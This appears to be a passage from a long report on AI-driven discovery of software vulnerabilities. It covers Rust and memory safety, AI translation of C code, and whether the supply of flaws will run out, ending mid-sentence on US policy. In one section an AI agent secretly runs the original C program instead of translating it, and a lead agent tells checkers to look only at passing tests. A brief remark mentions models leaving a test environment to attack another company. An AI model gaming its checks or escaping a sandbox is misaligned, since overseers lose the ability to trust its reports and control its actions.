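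Weston's argument starts with security boundaries, the barriers that separate things that shouldn't mix. A hypervisor lets several customers' systems share one physical machine without reaching each other's data. A sandbox keeps a program, such as the code on a web page, from accessing the rest of the computer. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) quotes Weston as saying that every security control relies on these boundaries "not being easy to undermine".

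The software behind these boundaries has flaws because people write it. Companies could trust it because the flaws were scarce and expensive to find, and because attackers mostly went around the boundaries by stealing passwords or tricking employees. According to CIO Dive, Weston said attackers use only 90 exploits a year, compared with tens of thousands of documented flaws. VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws among those published in 2025 alone, so he may have meant a narrower group, such as zero-days.

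Weston then argued that AI is ending this scarcity, for exploits as well as flaws. Microsoft's code-scanning harness, MDASH, found more than 200 flaws in the Linux kernel that the company uses in its cloud. An added module automatically produced 182 demonstrations from about 200 of them, and Weston said many were fully working exploits. The rest may only crash the machine. He also cited ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, on which AI produced about 157 working exploits, or 17 per cent. That rate is a better guide to how often a flaw becomes a usable attack than the 91 per cent for MDASH's demonstrations.

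If flaws are easy to find and exploits are easy to write, a defender who answers each one separately has to keep up with attackers who have fewer constraints, while policies, audits and budgets slow companies down. Bospar's *Why Comms Teams Should Pay Attention to Black Hat's AI Security Keynote* (2026), a public relations agency's account of the talk, reports that detection also gets harder, because it often depends on recognising an attacker's tools, which now change quickly. Weston called answering attackers move for move "hand-to-hand combat" and said that defenders would lose it.

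The weakest step in the argument is the inference that more flaws will lead to more attacks. By both VulnCheck's and Google's counts, the number of exploited flaws has so far risen more slowly than the number discovered. But rebuilding software takes years, so a company that waits for attacks to catch up with discoveries will start too late.

### What the ninefold increase counts

Weston said Microsoft was seeing "nine times the vulnerability volume that we were in March". According to CIO Dive, "volume" here means the number of CVEs that Microsoft's Security Response Center processes in a month, and it was doubling every six weeks. The two figures are consistent, since at that rate the volume would grow ninefold in 19 weeks, roughly the time from late March to the keynote.

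The figure therefore measures the workload of Microsoft's response team. It doesn't measure attacks or severity, and it doesn't show that programmers are making more mistakes. A flaw introduced in 2012 and found by an AI agent in July adds to July's volume, as does one that Microsoft's own tools found before any attacker knew of it.

Published fixes rose less steeply, to 622 in Microsoft's July release, less than four times April's 169, perhaps because many of the flaws in process were still waiting for a patch. Weston said he didn't know whether the six-week doubling would continue. At that rate, published fixes would have grown from July's total to about 2,800 in October. Microsoft released more than 1,400, which was still over twice July's total.

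### Memory-safe languages

Weston's main remedy is to write software in languages that prevent memory errors, which he said account for about 70 per cent of vulnerabilities. Suppose the invented calendar stores seven numbers in a row in memory, one for each day's appointments, followed by part of a password. If someone asks for day nine, a program in C, the language of much of the world's system software, may count nine places along and return whatever is stored there. If the request changes a number, the program may overwrite something important, which can let an attacker take control.

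In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program checks whether day nine exists. Day nine doesn't exist, so the program reports an error or stops. A C programmer can write the same check but has to remember to do so every time.

Rust catches some other mistakes before the program runs. Every value has a single owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner is no longer in use. The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a runnable program, rejects code that tries to use the value afterwards. Programmers can get around some of these rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. Inside those blocks, programmers are again partly responsible for avoiding memory errors.

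The 70 per cent figure is for critical systems such as Windows and the Chrome browser, which contain a lot of C and C++, not for software in general. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a talk by a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, uses it this way and cites a 2023 presentation by Weston himself. In the Palo Alto Networks scan, which mostly covered languages that already prevent most memory errors, only 4 per cent of the flaws were memory or calculation errors.

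Weston cited Google as evidence that switching works. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026) reports him saying that memory errors fell from about 75 per cent of Google's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 per cent in 2025, with none reported in 5 million lines of new, safer code. Google's own account, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), shows that the 2025 figures cover only its Android operating system. It also describes one memory error in the Rust code, which Google caught before release.

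The number of memory errors per line of code is better evidence than their share of all flaws, which could fall just because other flaws had become more common. Google found one memory error in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if Google had missed nine errors in Rust for every one it found, the rate would be two per million lines, 500 times lower than for C and C++.

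Vander Stoep also reports that Android's Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than its C++ changes, and that Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. About 4 per cent of the Rust code was in unsafe blocks. The team concentrated on new and actively developed code, so these results don't show the effects of translating an old program into Rust.

### Proofs, configuration files and smaller targets

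Weston acknowledged to SiliconANGLE that a safer language leaves other kinds of flaws, so he recommended formal verification for the most critical boundaries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for all of a program's inputs, not just the ones tested.

Suppose a program averages two whole numbers, a and b, and can store only values from 0 to 255. It adds them and halves the total. Every test with small numbers passes, but 200 plus 100 is 300, which doesn't fit. The stored total wraps round to 44, and the program gives an average of 22 instead of 150. Anyone who tries to prove that the total always fits will discover the problem. If a is the smaller number, the formula a + (b − a)/2 is safe, because b − a is never more than 255 and the answer always lies between a and b.

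A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. If that property is that the answer lies "between a and b", a program that always returns a satisfies it without computing the average. Similarly, someone could prove that the calendar never reads outside its own memory even if it shows everyone's appointments to everyone.

Proofs have traditionally taken so much expert work that few programs have them. Weston said Microsoft had used AI agents to massively increase its output of proofs, and that the work had exposed a flaw that would have been "pretty catastrophic" if shipped, in code that had passed every test and a review by human experts. This is one anecdote without details. Still, there is good reason to trust AI more with proofs than with patches, because a simple program can check every step of a formal proof and people need only judge whether it proves the right thing. Patches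 have no such check, which is why 1Password's graders could miss so many bad ones.

How closely the proof matches the real machine also matters. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* (2024) argues that no method of protection can be considered final. It recommends looking for evidence that a system protected by the method is still insecure, correcting both the system and the method, and then looking again.

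Forrester lists infrastructure as code among Weston's other remedies. Servers, networks and access rules are described in files that software applies, instead of administrators setting up each machine by hand. A company can review a change before it takes effect, and can automatically reject any file that would put a database on the open internet. This prevents many forgotten exceptions and settings that drift apart. It doesn't address flaws in the database software, and a mistake in a shared file reaches every machine that uses it. The system that applies the files also becomes a target. Microsoft warned in its notice for the conference that a build pipeline can become a way in for attackers.

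Weston also called for a smaller attack surface, meaning less software in use and less of it within an attacker's reach. Unlike the other remedies, this works against every kind of flaw, including those nobody has found. The Linux maintainers reduced their attack surface by deleting old drivers, and CISA's directive encourages agencies to reduce theirs by giving them more time to fix many flaws on machines that outsiders can't reach. Some software must stay exposed, however, such as a booking site that has to accept bookings from strangers.

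These last two remedies matter most to organisations that buy their software. A hospital can't rewrite its appointment system in Rust or prove it correct, but it can take the system off the internet. It will still need patches, and Weston's plan included automated patching.

### The reply on Thursday

The next day, Yan Shoshitaishvili gave a keynote mainly about the kernel experiment. According to Forrester, he also described attempts to rewrite critical C and C++ libraries in Rust and said the bugs had not disappeared. That result seemed to undercut Weston's advice.

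Forrester doesn't say which kinds of bug survived. The result fits the October paper from Shoshitaishvili's university, in which old flaws reappeared in AI-written Rust versions of C libraries. Other rewrites are clearer evidence of which bugs tend to survive.

The best-documented case is coreutils, the basic Linux commands for jobs such as copying and deleting files. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, adopted a Rust rewrite and paid the security company Zellic to audit it. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* (2026) reports that the audit found 113 issues in two rounds. In April, Canonical disclosed 44 CVEs, most of them from the audit.

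None of the 44 was a memory error, according to *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by corrode, which sells Rust training. The largest group involved commands that checked a file and then acted on it without making sure nobody had swapped it in between. Some commands crashed on unusual file names. Others behaved differently from the originals. For example, the original `kill -1` requires the user to specify which process to signal, while the rewrite tried to stop every visible process.

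corrode also lists nine bugs in the C originals between 2021 and 2026, nearly all of them memory errors, and none of that type in the rewrite over a comparable period. The audit may have missed some. The originals have also had 40 years in which people could find and fix their logic errors, so the rewrite's larger number of those may partly reflect its age. Ubuntu kept the C versions of three commands, `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, for its April release because of the file-swapping problem. Holwerda (2026), in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*, reports that developers had fixed it by September and that Ubuntu was switching those over too.

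AI agents found a similar mixture of flaws in Rust software. On the day of Shoshitaishvili's keynote, Sergei G (2026) reported in *rust-in-peace* 63 flaws confirmed with working demonstrations. These included crashes, inputs that made a program extremely slow, ordinary logic errors, and some numbers truncated before reaching unsafe code. The last group shows that memory errors remain possible in Rust. They can also occur when Rust calls a C library, because Rust's compiler can't check the C code. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) used AI agents to audit Rust code that makes such calls.

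The table gives the usual effect of moving code from C to Rust.

| Mistake | In C | In Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading past the end of a list | May expose or corrupt memory | Reports an error or stops |
| Using memory after releasing it | May corrupt memory | Compiler rejects the code |
| Forgetting to check who may see an appointment | Exposes the appointment | Exposes the appointment |
| Checking one file and then acting on another | Changes the wrong file | Changes the wrong file |
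| A function that calls itself without limit | Crashes | Crashes |
| A memory error in an unsafe block or a C library | May corrupt memory | May corrupt memory |

The first two rows assume that the Rust code is outside unsafe blocks. Even there, a program that stops can be a security problem, since an attacker who can stop a hospital's booking system at will can do harm. Stopping a program is usually a smaller problem than letting the attacker take over the machine.

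Weston and Shoshitaishvili therefore disagree less than Forrester's joke implies. Weston never promised that Rust would remove every flaw, and his best evidence comes from new code. Shoshitaishvili was describing rewrites, which can copy an old logic error into the new language. A sensible reading of both talks is that Rust makes memory errors much rarer, but other kinds of flaws still have to be found. The advice to adopt Rust is still sound, but a company would be making a mistake if it cut back on reviews because its software is now in Rust.

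### Whether AI makes rewriting affordable

Old C and C++ code is the larger difficulty for Weston's plan. The Linux kernel alone has more than 30 million lines, and Weston acknowledged that expense had held back work on memory errors. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to automate translating C into Rust. *The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposes using AI to secure 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030.

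Early tools were poor at translating C to Rust. In *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested four tools from before May 2025 on 116 small C programs, each with a known memory flaw. Of the 464 resulting Rust programs, 342 didn't compile at first, though an AI agent later repaired most of those. The original flaw survived in 177, and the researchers counted 77 new bugs. Three of the four tools begin with a literal translation into unsafe Rust and then try to make it safer, so whatever they fail to convert keeps C's risks.

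A newer system, Reboot, did much better. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used it to translate six interpreters (programs that run other programs) with no unsafe blocks. Reboot first removes nearly all of an interpreter's features. AI agents translate what remains, then restore the features one or a few at a time, while other agents test each stage. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed at most 11 short interventions by a person.

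To see how translation affected security flaws, the researchers put 20 old CVEs back into one interpreter and translated it. Fourteen disappeared. Four no longer corrupted memory but could still cause other problems, usually a crash. The remaining two were functions that called themselves without limit. The model may have reproduced published fixes from its training data for some of these flaws, which would make the method look safer than it is.

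The interpreters had about 6,000 to 23,000 lines, so translating them cost somewhere between 2 and 28 cents a line. At those rates, translating 100 million lines would cost $2 million to $28 million in AI use, which is little for software on that scale. The expensive part would be getting the translations to behave like the originals. All six passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62 to 92 per cent of tests they had never seen. On a standard test suite for JavaScript, one translation passed 84 per cent of the tests its C original passed. Each remaining difference could break something that depends on the old behaviour, as `kill -1` did. Five of the six were also typically 28 to 51 per cent slower than the originals, which would be hard to accept in a kernel.

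Results also depend on how closely the agents are supervised. When Wang and colleagues tried to translate the largest interpreter in one go, the agent first secretly ran the original C program instead of translating it. On the second attempt, the lead agent told the checkers to look only at tests that already passed. These experiments used a model from 2025, so newer models may need less supervision, but a translation still needs tests that its translator can't see or change.

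Some old code may not need translating. CHERI, a processor design from researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, makes the hardware check memory accesses. The researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, refers to a study in which they adapted 6 million lines of existing code to CHERI. This approach avoids a rewrite but protects only people who have the new processors.

Until rewriting code gets cheaper, the best components to rewrite are small ones that handle data from untrusted sources. Google has done this in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, which now uses Rust code to read images, fonts and the common data format JSON. Sergei G still found two bugs in Chromium's Rust image code and three in a set of font tools. Other programs often use such components through two or three layers of other people's software, and the developers at each layer have to adopt a bug fix before it reaches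 users.

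## Whether the supply of software flaws will run out

Weston's remedies will take years, and most existing software will stay in use in the meantime. In the WeLiveSecurity article that reported the Arizona State counts, Tony Anscombe raised the more hopeful possibility that AI could find so many of that software's flaws that few remain.

Anscombe notes that human research into flaws is slow and expensive. It has still produced more discoveries each year, perhaps because there were more researchers, more software and more money in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). But people could never have searched everything that programmers wrote over the past 30 years. AI works at a large enough scale that it might search all of this old code, and after that only better models would find new flaws in it. Developers, meanwhile, would presumably run the same models on new software before releasing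 it. Discoveries would peak and then fall, leaving what Anscombe calls a "meadow of peace and calm". He adds that this may be a dream, or "my misplaced optimism".

The prediction assumes that old software holds a finite stock of flaws, that AI can search all of that software, and that developers will scan new software before release. Anscombe also takes for granted that maintainers will fix what AI finds, which the backlogs at curl and the Linux kernel make doubtful. The first assumption is trivially true, because a finite program can contain only so many mistakes. It is harder to tell whether there are few enough for anyone to find nearly all of them.

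### Sparse or dense flaws

Security researchers were debating whether the supply of flaws would run out long before AI could find them. The usual justification for looking is that every flaw fixed is one fewer for criminals to find. If that is right, discoveries in any one program should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in a 2004 paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, and couldn't rule out that the rate stayed constant over long periods. If the rate was constant, Rescorla argued, there was no reason to believe that disclosing flaws reduced the total cost of break-ins, and disclosure might even increase it by telling attackers about flaws they would never have found.

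Failing to rule out a constant rate is a much weaker result than finding one, and the data were poor. Lemos (2004), replying on the security mailing list Bugtraq, noted that the number of vulnerabilities logged at CERT, a US response centre, seemed to have fallen, despite having argued against using those numbers to judge trends.

OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, provided better evidence. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs that its flaws were running out. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), a larger study, followed OpenBSD through 7.5 years and fifteen versions to see whether its security improved or worsened with age. It showed that the decline in flaws began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated.

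Ozment and Schechter found that 61 per cent of the code in the final version they studied had not changed since the first. Of the flaws reported during the study, 62 per cent were already in that first version. Reports of these old flaws became rarer, but slowly, and the median old flaw survived at least 2.6 years.

Dan Geer raised this question in a 2014 Black Hat keynote. He proposed that the US government buy every software flaw on the market, at ten times any rival's offer, and make them all public. Each purchase would noticeably reduce the number available to attackers if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, the government could keep buying indefinitely and attackers would use others.

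The denser the flaws in software, the less often two people should find the same one independently. In 2017 researchers at RAND, a US think tank, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that their owners had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a collection each year. At that rate, half would still be secret after almost 12 years. The low rate could mean that flaws are dense or that few people were looking.

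In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, but today's developers didn't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. These findings support Anscombe on old software but give less reason for optimism about new software.

A fall in discoveries can also mean that fewer people are working on the problem. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and smaller numbers for two Apache server programs. If flaws were getting rarer and harder to fix, the rate of fixes should have dropped. Instead, for Mozilla and one of the Apache programs, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

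### A model of the stock

Suppose a program contains 2,000 flaws that current AI models can find. Each year, maintainers find and fix 40 per cent of the flaws present at the start of the year, while programmers add 200 new ones. In the first year the program loses 800 flaws and gains 200, which leaves 1,400. After the second year it has 1,040, and after the third 824.

The stock stops falling at 500, because 40 per cent of 500 is 200, the same number that programmers add each year. In general, it settles at the number added each year divided by the share removed. Discoveries drop from 800 a year to 200, a decline like the one Anscombe predicts, but they never drop below 200. If maintainers searched harder and removed 80 per cent of the flaws each year, the stock would settle at 250, but they would still find 200 a year.

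Now suppose that a stronger model arrives at the start of the fourth year and can find 1,000 flaws that earlier models couldn't.

| Year | Found, same model throughout | Left at end of year | Found, stronger model from year 4 | Left at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,400 | 800 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 560 | 1,040 | 560 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 416 | 824 | 416 | 824 |
| 4 | 330 | 694 | 730 | 1,294 |
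| 5 | 278 | 617 | 518 | 977 |
| 6 | 247 | 570 | 391 | 786 |

Discoveries in the fourth year jump almost back to where they started. The extra 1,000 flaws were in the software all along, so the three years of decline didn't mean that the program was nearly clean. Anscombe allows for later discoveries of this kind, but if stronger models arrive every few months, as they did in 2026, a new peak could begin before the last one has passed.

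The model also assumes that every fix works. If a quarter of them failed, maintainers would remove only 30 per cent of the stock a year, and it would settle at 667. Given 1Password's results, a quarter is an optimistic guess for unreviewed AI patches to complex flaws.

Another simplification is to treat every flaw as equally easy to find. In practice, people find the easy ones first. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models this with a power law, in which the rate of discovery drops quickly at first and then more slowly, so some flaws turn up only after a very long time. The paper treats ten flaws as typical for the first week of a bug bounty.

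Suppose, for example, that the rate of discovery is inversely proportional to the time spent searching, so that people find ten flaws in the first week, five in the second and one in the tenth. They would find about 45 in a year. An AI system that worked ten times as fast would find about 68, or about 50% more. Each further doubling of the total effort would add about seven. AI could therefore cause a sharp peak and a steep fall in discoveries without exhausting the supply of flaws.

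Real programs contain a finite number of flaws, but according to the paper, human searchers show no sign of exhausting them yet. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of bug bounties, likewise predicts that there will always be flaws to find as long as somebody pays for the search.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but two searches of the same code can give an estimate. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next have marks. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a software version of this method, which it attributes to Geer. One team looks for flaws and leaves them unfixed, then a second team searches the same code.

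Suppose the first team finds 900 flaws, the second finds 600, and 300 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If its 600 flaws are also a third of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 1,800. Together the teams found 1,200 different flaws, so about 600 remain.

The estimate is too low if both teams favour the same easy flaws. Suppose the program really contains 400 easy flaws and 2,400 hard ones:

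| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 400 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| First team finds | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Second team finds | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Found by both | 225 | 75 | 300 |

The totals for the two teams are the same as before, so they would again estimate 1,800 flaws and think 600 remained, when 1,600 actually do, most of them hard to find.

AI searches probably have this problem, because models learn from much of the same public code and people often use them to look for known kinds of flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* describes a system that extracts patterns from old CVEs and looks for related flaws in other software. Two systems built this way would find many of the same flaws and could both miss unfamiliar kinds.

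Searches with different strengths cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. In Palo Alto Networks' comparison of models on 14 projects, the least productive model found 139 flaws, 93 of which no other model found, so at most 46 were among the 235 found by the most productive model. The same calculation then gives an estimate of at least 710 flaws in total, about twice as many as the two models found between them. That may be too high, because the models may specialise in different flaws and because a false positive from one is unlikely to appear on the other's list.

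The estimate also applies only to code that stays the same. *Vulnerability Forecasting* warns that developers who change a program quickly may add flaws faster than anyone fixes them.

### OpenAI's search of the kernel

The Linux kernel is a good test of Anscombe's prediction because several groups searched it with AI in 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes the best documented of the large searches. OpenAI looked for flaws that let someone with limited access to a Linux machine gain access to "root", the account that has full control of it.

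*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the stages of the system's work. Scout agents chose which parts of the code to examine, and analyst agents read those parts for suspicious logic. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine. Exploit agents then tested whether an attacker could use the flaw despite the kernel's usual defences. Finally, the system drafted a patch for people to review. The system used a model that OpenAI released the next day as GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers only.

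Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number that passed each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws examined | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws that give full control | 948 |

The drop from 1,169 to 948 came partly from recognising variants of the same flaw. The 1,724 may contain variants too. If they were equally common there, the number of distinct flaws would be about 1,400.

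An AI run found 948 flaws in Linux in about 30 hours, according to Amprazis (2026) in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*. The run cost $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. Amprazis reports that bug bounties for the same flaws would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. Those bounties reflect how scarce such flaws used to be, and nobody would keep paying them if flaws arrived a thousand at a time.

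Even 1,400 would be a lot for one search. Ozment and Schechter measured the code that OpenBSD's developers had added or changed in each version, and the highest density they found was 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines. The kernel has about 40 million lines, according to TechSpot, so 1,400 flaws would be 0.035 per thousand. In 30 hours, OpenAI's agents found about as many flaws per line as people had reported over several years in OpenBSD's worst batch of new code. The kernel may be less secure than OpenBSD, but the old densities probably also left out most of the flaws in OpenBSD's code. Ozment and Schechter expected the densities to rise as people reported more flaws.

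### What a stronger model added

In a similar run in July, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 distinct flaws that gave full control, at a cost of $513,690. The October run found 5.7 times as many, although developers had spent the intervening three months fixing and hardening the kernel. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that both runs used the same harness, so a better workflow can't explain the difference.

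More spending might explain part of the increase. At July's cost per flaw, $1.21 million would have bought about 390 flaws, and probably fewer, because each additional flaw is usually harder to find. The October run found about 2.4 times that number, so the stronger model made a large difference even after accounting for the extra spending.

This resembles the fourth year of the invented program, but it happened within three months. The number of flaws that AI could find and exploit grew even though maintainers were fixing flaws throughout. The Arizona State team had raised its kernel count mainly by improving the workflow around older models. Newer models and better workflows can therefore each expose flaws that an earlier search missed, and neither approach had clearly reached its limit by November.

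The system reproduced 555 flaws without producing a working exploit for them. Some may still leak information, and a later model might be able to exploit others. On ExploitGym, the benchmark that Weston cited, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

### How many were already public

OpenAI's run and its analysis took ten days. By the end, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for 43, and 299 (32 per cent) were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, 403 of the flaws were public in some form, leaving 545 that weren't.

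OpenAI's cyber model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for all of them, but only 61, or 6 per cent, had been fixed at the time. Headlines such as *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) could give readers the impression that all 948 had been fixed. *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an Axios report that people reviewed the findings before sending them to maintainers, which limits how quickly the rest can be fixed. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports by then, starting with the most serious flaws.

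Still, at a pace of 61 fixes in ten days, maintainers would get through all 948 in about five months, much faster than the 40 per cent a year in the model. They may slow down once they have dealt with the simple ones, and they also have other groups' reports to read.

The 299 flaws under discussion may also be evidence on Geer's question. Radar Digital notes that the figures partly reflect the Linux developers' own work, so other people had found some of these flaws independently. If that were true of most of the 299, strong searchers would be finding the same kernel flaws far more often than RAND's estimate of 5.7 per cent a year, which would suggest that the flaws today's models can find are fairly sparse. But some of the discussions may have started with OpenAI's own reports, and the published figures don't separate those from the independent finds.

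Comparing OpenAI's list with the roughly 1,000 flaws from Arizona State would help more. If the 1,724 flaws that OpenAI reproduced included 500 of the university's, the overlap method would give a total of about 3,400, but if they included only 50, the total would be about 34,000. Maintainers had fixed some of the university's flaws by October, so the comparison would have to leave those out. A second run of OpenAI's system on the same version of the kernel would also help. If it found mostly the same flaws, that model would already have found most of what it could.

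### Other well-searched software

Security researchers have studied Firefox for more than 20 years, and Shi and colleagues found that it had become more secure. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. According to Bot Mutiny, the model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought.

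Many of the flaws that AI finds in such projects are old. Anthropic reports that many of those found with Mythos had existed for ten or twenty years. The oldest, in OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the programmer who added the faulty code in November 1998 recalls doing so. That flaw was present for almost all of the 22 years over which Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD became more secure. They may have been right about the trend, but a falling number of reports was weak evidence of what people had missed.

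The age of these flaws also gives Anscombe's argument some support. If AI is mostly finding mistakes from the 1990s and 2000s, today's totals include decades of accumulated errors, each of which maintainers need to fix only once. A project that clears this backlog should then have only the flaws in newer code to fix, plus any that stronger models find in the old code.

The number of CVEs per Linux kernel release showed no sign of peaking by early September. It had already at least tripled, and TechSpot thought version 7.3 could pass 2,000. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 for version 7.2, based on its reading of Greg Kroah-Hartman's chart. Because the kernel team assigns CVE numbers generously, the rise is a better measure of how many flaws people are finding than of how much danger users are in.

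### New code, and code written by AI

Even if AI worked through all the old software, developers would still be writing more. Anscombe expects them to scan it first, and some companies have started. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes how Okta, which sells login systems, built a scanning pipeline around AI models it could use before their public release. Okta got the best results when human experts and AI agents worked together. In September, it expected that many of its customers were still planning how to adopt such models. Smaller developers may lack both the experts and the budget to do so.

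Cost matters for large projects too. A new kernel version comes out every nine or ten weeks, so fully searching each one at October's price would cost $6 million to $7 million a year. The companies that depend on Linux can afford that, but it is far beyond the budgets of most open-source projects of similar complexity. Searching only the changed code would be cheaper, but it could miss flaws that arise when a harmless-looking change interacts with unchanged code. Prices are also falling, with the cost per exploitable kernel flaw down from about $3,100 in July to $1,280 in October.

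The other uncertainty is how many flaws AI adds when it writes code. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot on 89 programming tasks, and about 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and found flaws in 45 per cent of the results. Newer models more often wrote code that ran, but their code was hardly more secure.

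Both groups chose tasks where security mistakes were easy to make, so these rates are much higher than everyday programming would produce. The models are also out of date. In the more recent 1Password study, between 4.5 and 8 per cent of the AI patches added a new flaw, though those patches were unusually difficult. It is reasonable to conclude that AI-written code still adds flaws, but not to predict how many from any of these percentages.

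The amount of code matters as well as its quality. Suppose AI halves the number of flaws per line in the invented program but lets the developers write three times as much code. They would then add 300 flaws a year instead of 200, and the stock would settle at 750 instead of 500. To bring the stock back to 500, maintainers would have to find and fix 60 per cent of the flaws each year.

If scanning before release caught two thirds of the 300 new flaws, however, only 100 would reach users, and the stock would settle at 250. Weston's safer languages would also help by preventing some flaws from being written. Only changes like these can bring a lasting fall in discoveries, because the old stock can be cleared only once. The flaws that still reach users will tend to be ones the developers' model can't detect, and a stronger model may find them a few months after release.

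### Whether defenders need to reach the end

Defenders can benefit long before they find the last flaw. Rescorla's doubts about disclosure depended on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaws independently. If attackers use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws as defenders, so each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used. The number of flaws that attackers' models can find then matters most, and the total can stay large without doing much harm.

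That number could get low if defenders always had the stronger model and enough time to use it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to approved defenders first for much the same reason. But given the Arizona State results with older models, a head start may be shorter than expected from the gap between models. Maintainers had fixed 6 per cent of the kernel flaws OpenAI found after ten days, and each fix still has to reach the machines that run Linux.

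Anscombe is therefore likely to be right about a peak for software that changes slowly and has enough maintainers. For software that grows quickly or has nobody to fix it, the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect one soon. Much of the software from the past 30 years has no active maintainer, so its flaws would remain even if AI found all of them.

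## The US government's case against prescriptive AI rules

In the opening keynote at Black Hat, Sean Cairncross, the White House National Cyber Director, argued against responding to the large number of flaws by regulating the AI industry with rules about who must test powerful AI models and who must fix what they find.

In CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), the director says that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and would be obsolete 48 hours after officials had finished it. He wanted "a flexible, adaptable structure" through which government and industry share information. After a breach, they would work out a remedy and adapt the structure accordingly. He contrasted this with a government writing rules "in a vacuum".

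Models change faster than officials usually write rules, though Cairncross almost certainly did not mean the 48 hours literally. OpenAI's system could exploit nearly six times as many Linux kernel flaws in October as in July. A rule based on what models could do in July might have been out of date before it took effect.

He also thought AI mostly exposes old weaknesses. According to IANS, he said AI models "bring latent problems to the surface" and that every organisation should quickly fix the easy ones. That describes kernel flaws that had gone unnoticed for years well, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in less well, because models that leave a test environment and attack another company are a new problem.

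Three officials then spoke on a panel. Nick Andersen of CISA, who called for "ruthless prioritization" there, supported Cairncross and praised the government's new clearing house, Gold Eagle, as an example of working with industry. Brett Leatherman of the FBI cited Operation Riptide, which led to the arrest of more than 200 people accused of cybercrime. Asked about staffing, Katherine Sutton of the War Department said that nobody wants a paediatrician to perform heart surgery. WeLiveSecurity takes this to mean that security teams lack specialists. The government needs them too, whether it writes rules or runs a clearing house.

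### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Most of the administration's alternative to regulation is in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. CyberScoop reports that the White House had earlier pulled the order just before its planned release, and that the final version lacked some parts the industry had opposed.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) treats the government's systems differently from private companies. It required the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives for civilian agencies within 30 days, and CISA issued Directive 26-04 eight days later. The administration was therefore willing to set prescriptive deadlines for its own agencies, even in a fast-moving field.

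For AI developers, the order describes a voluntary process:

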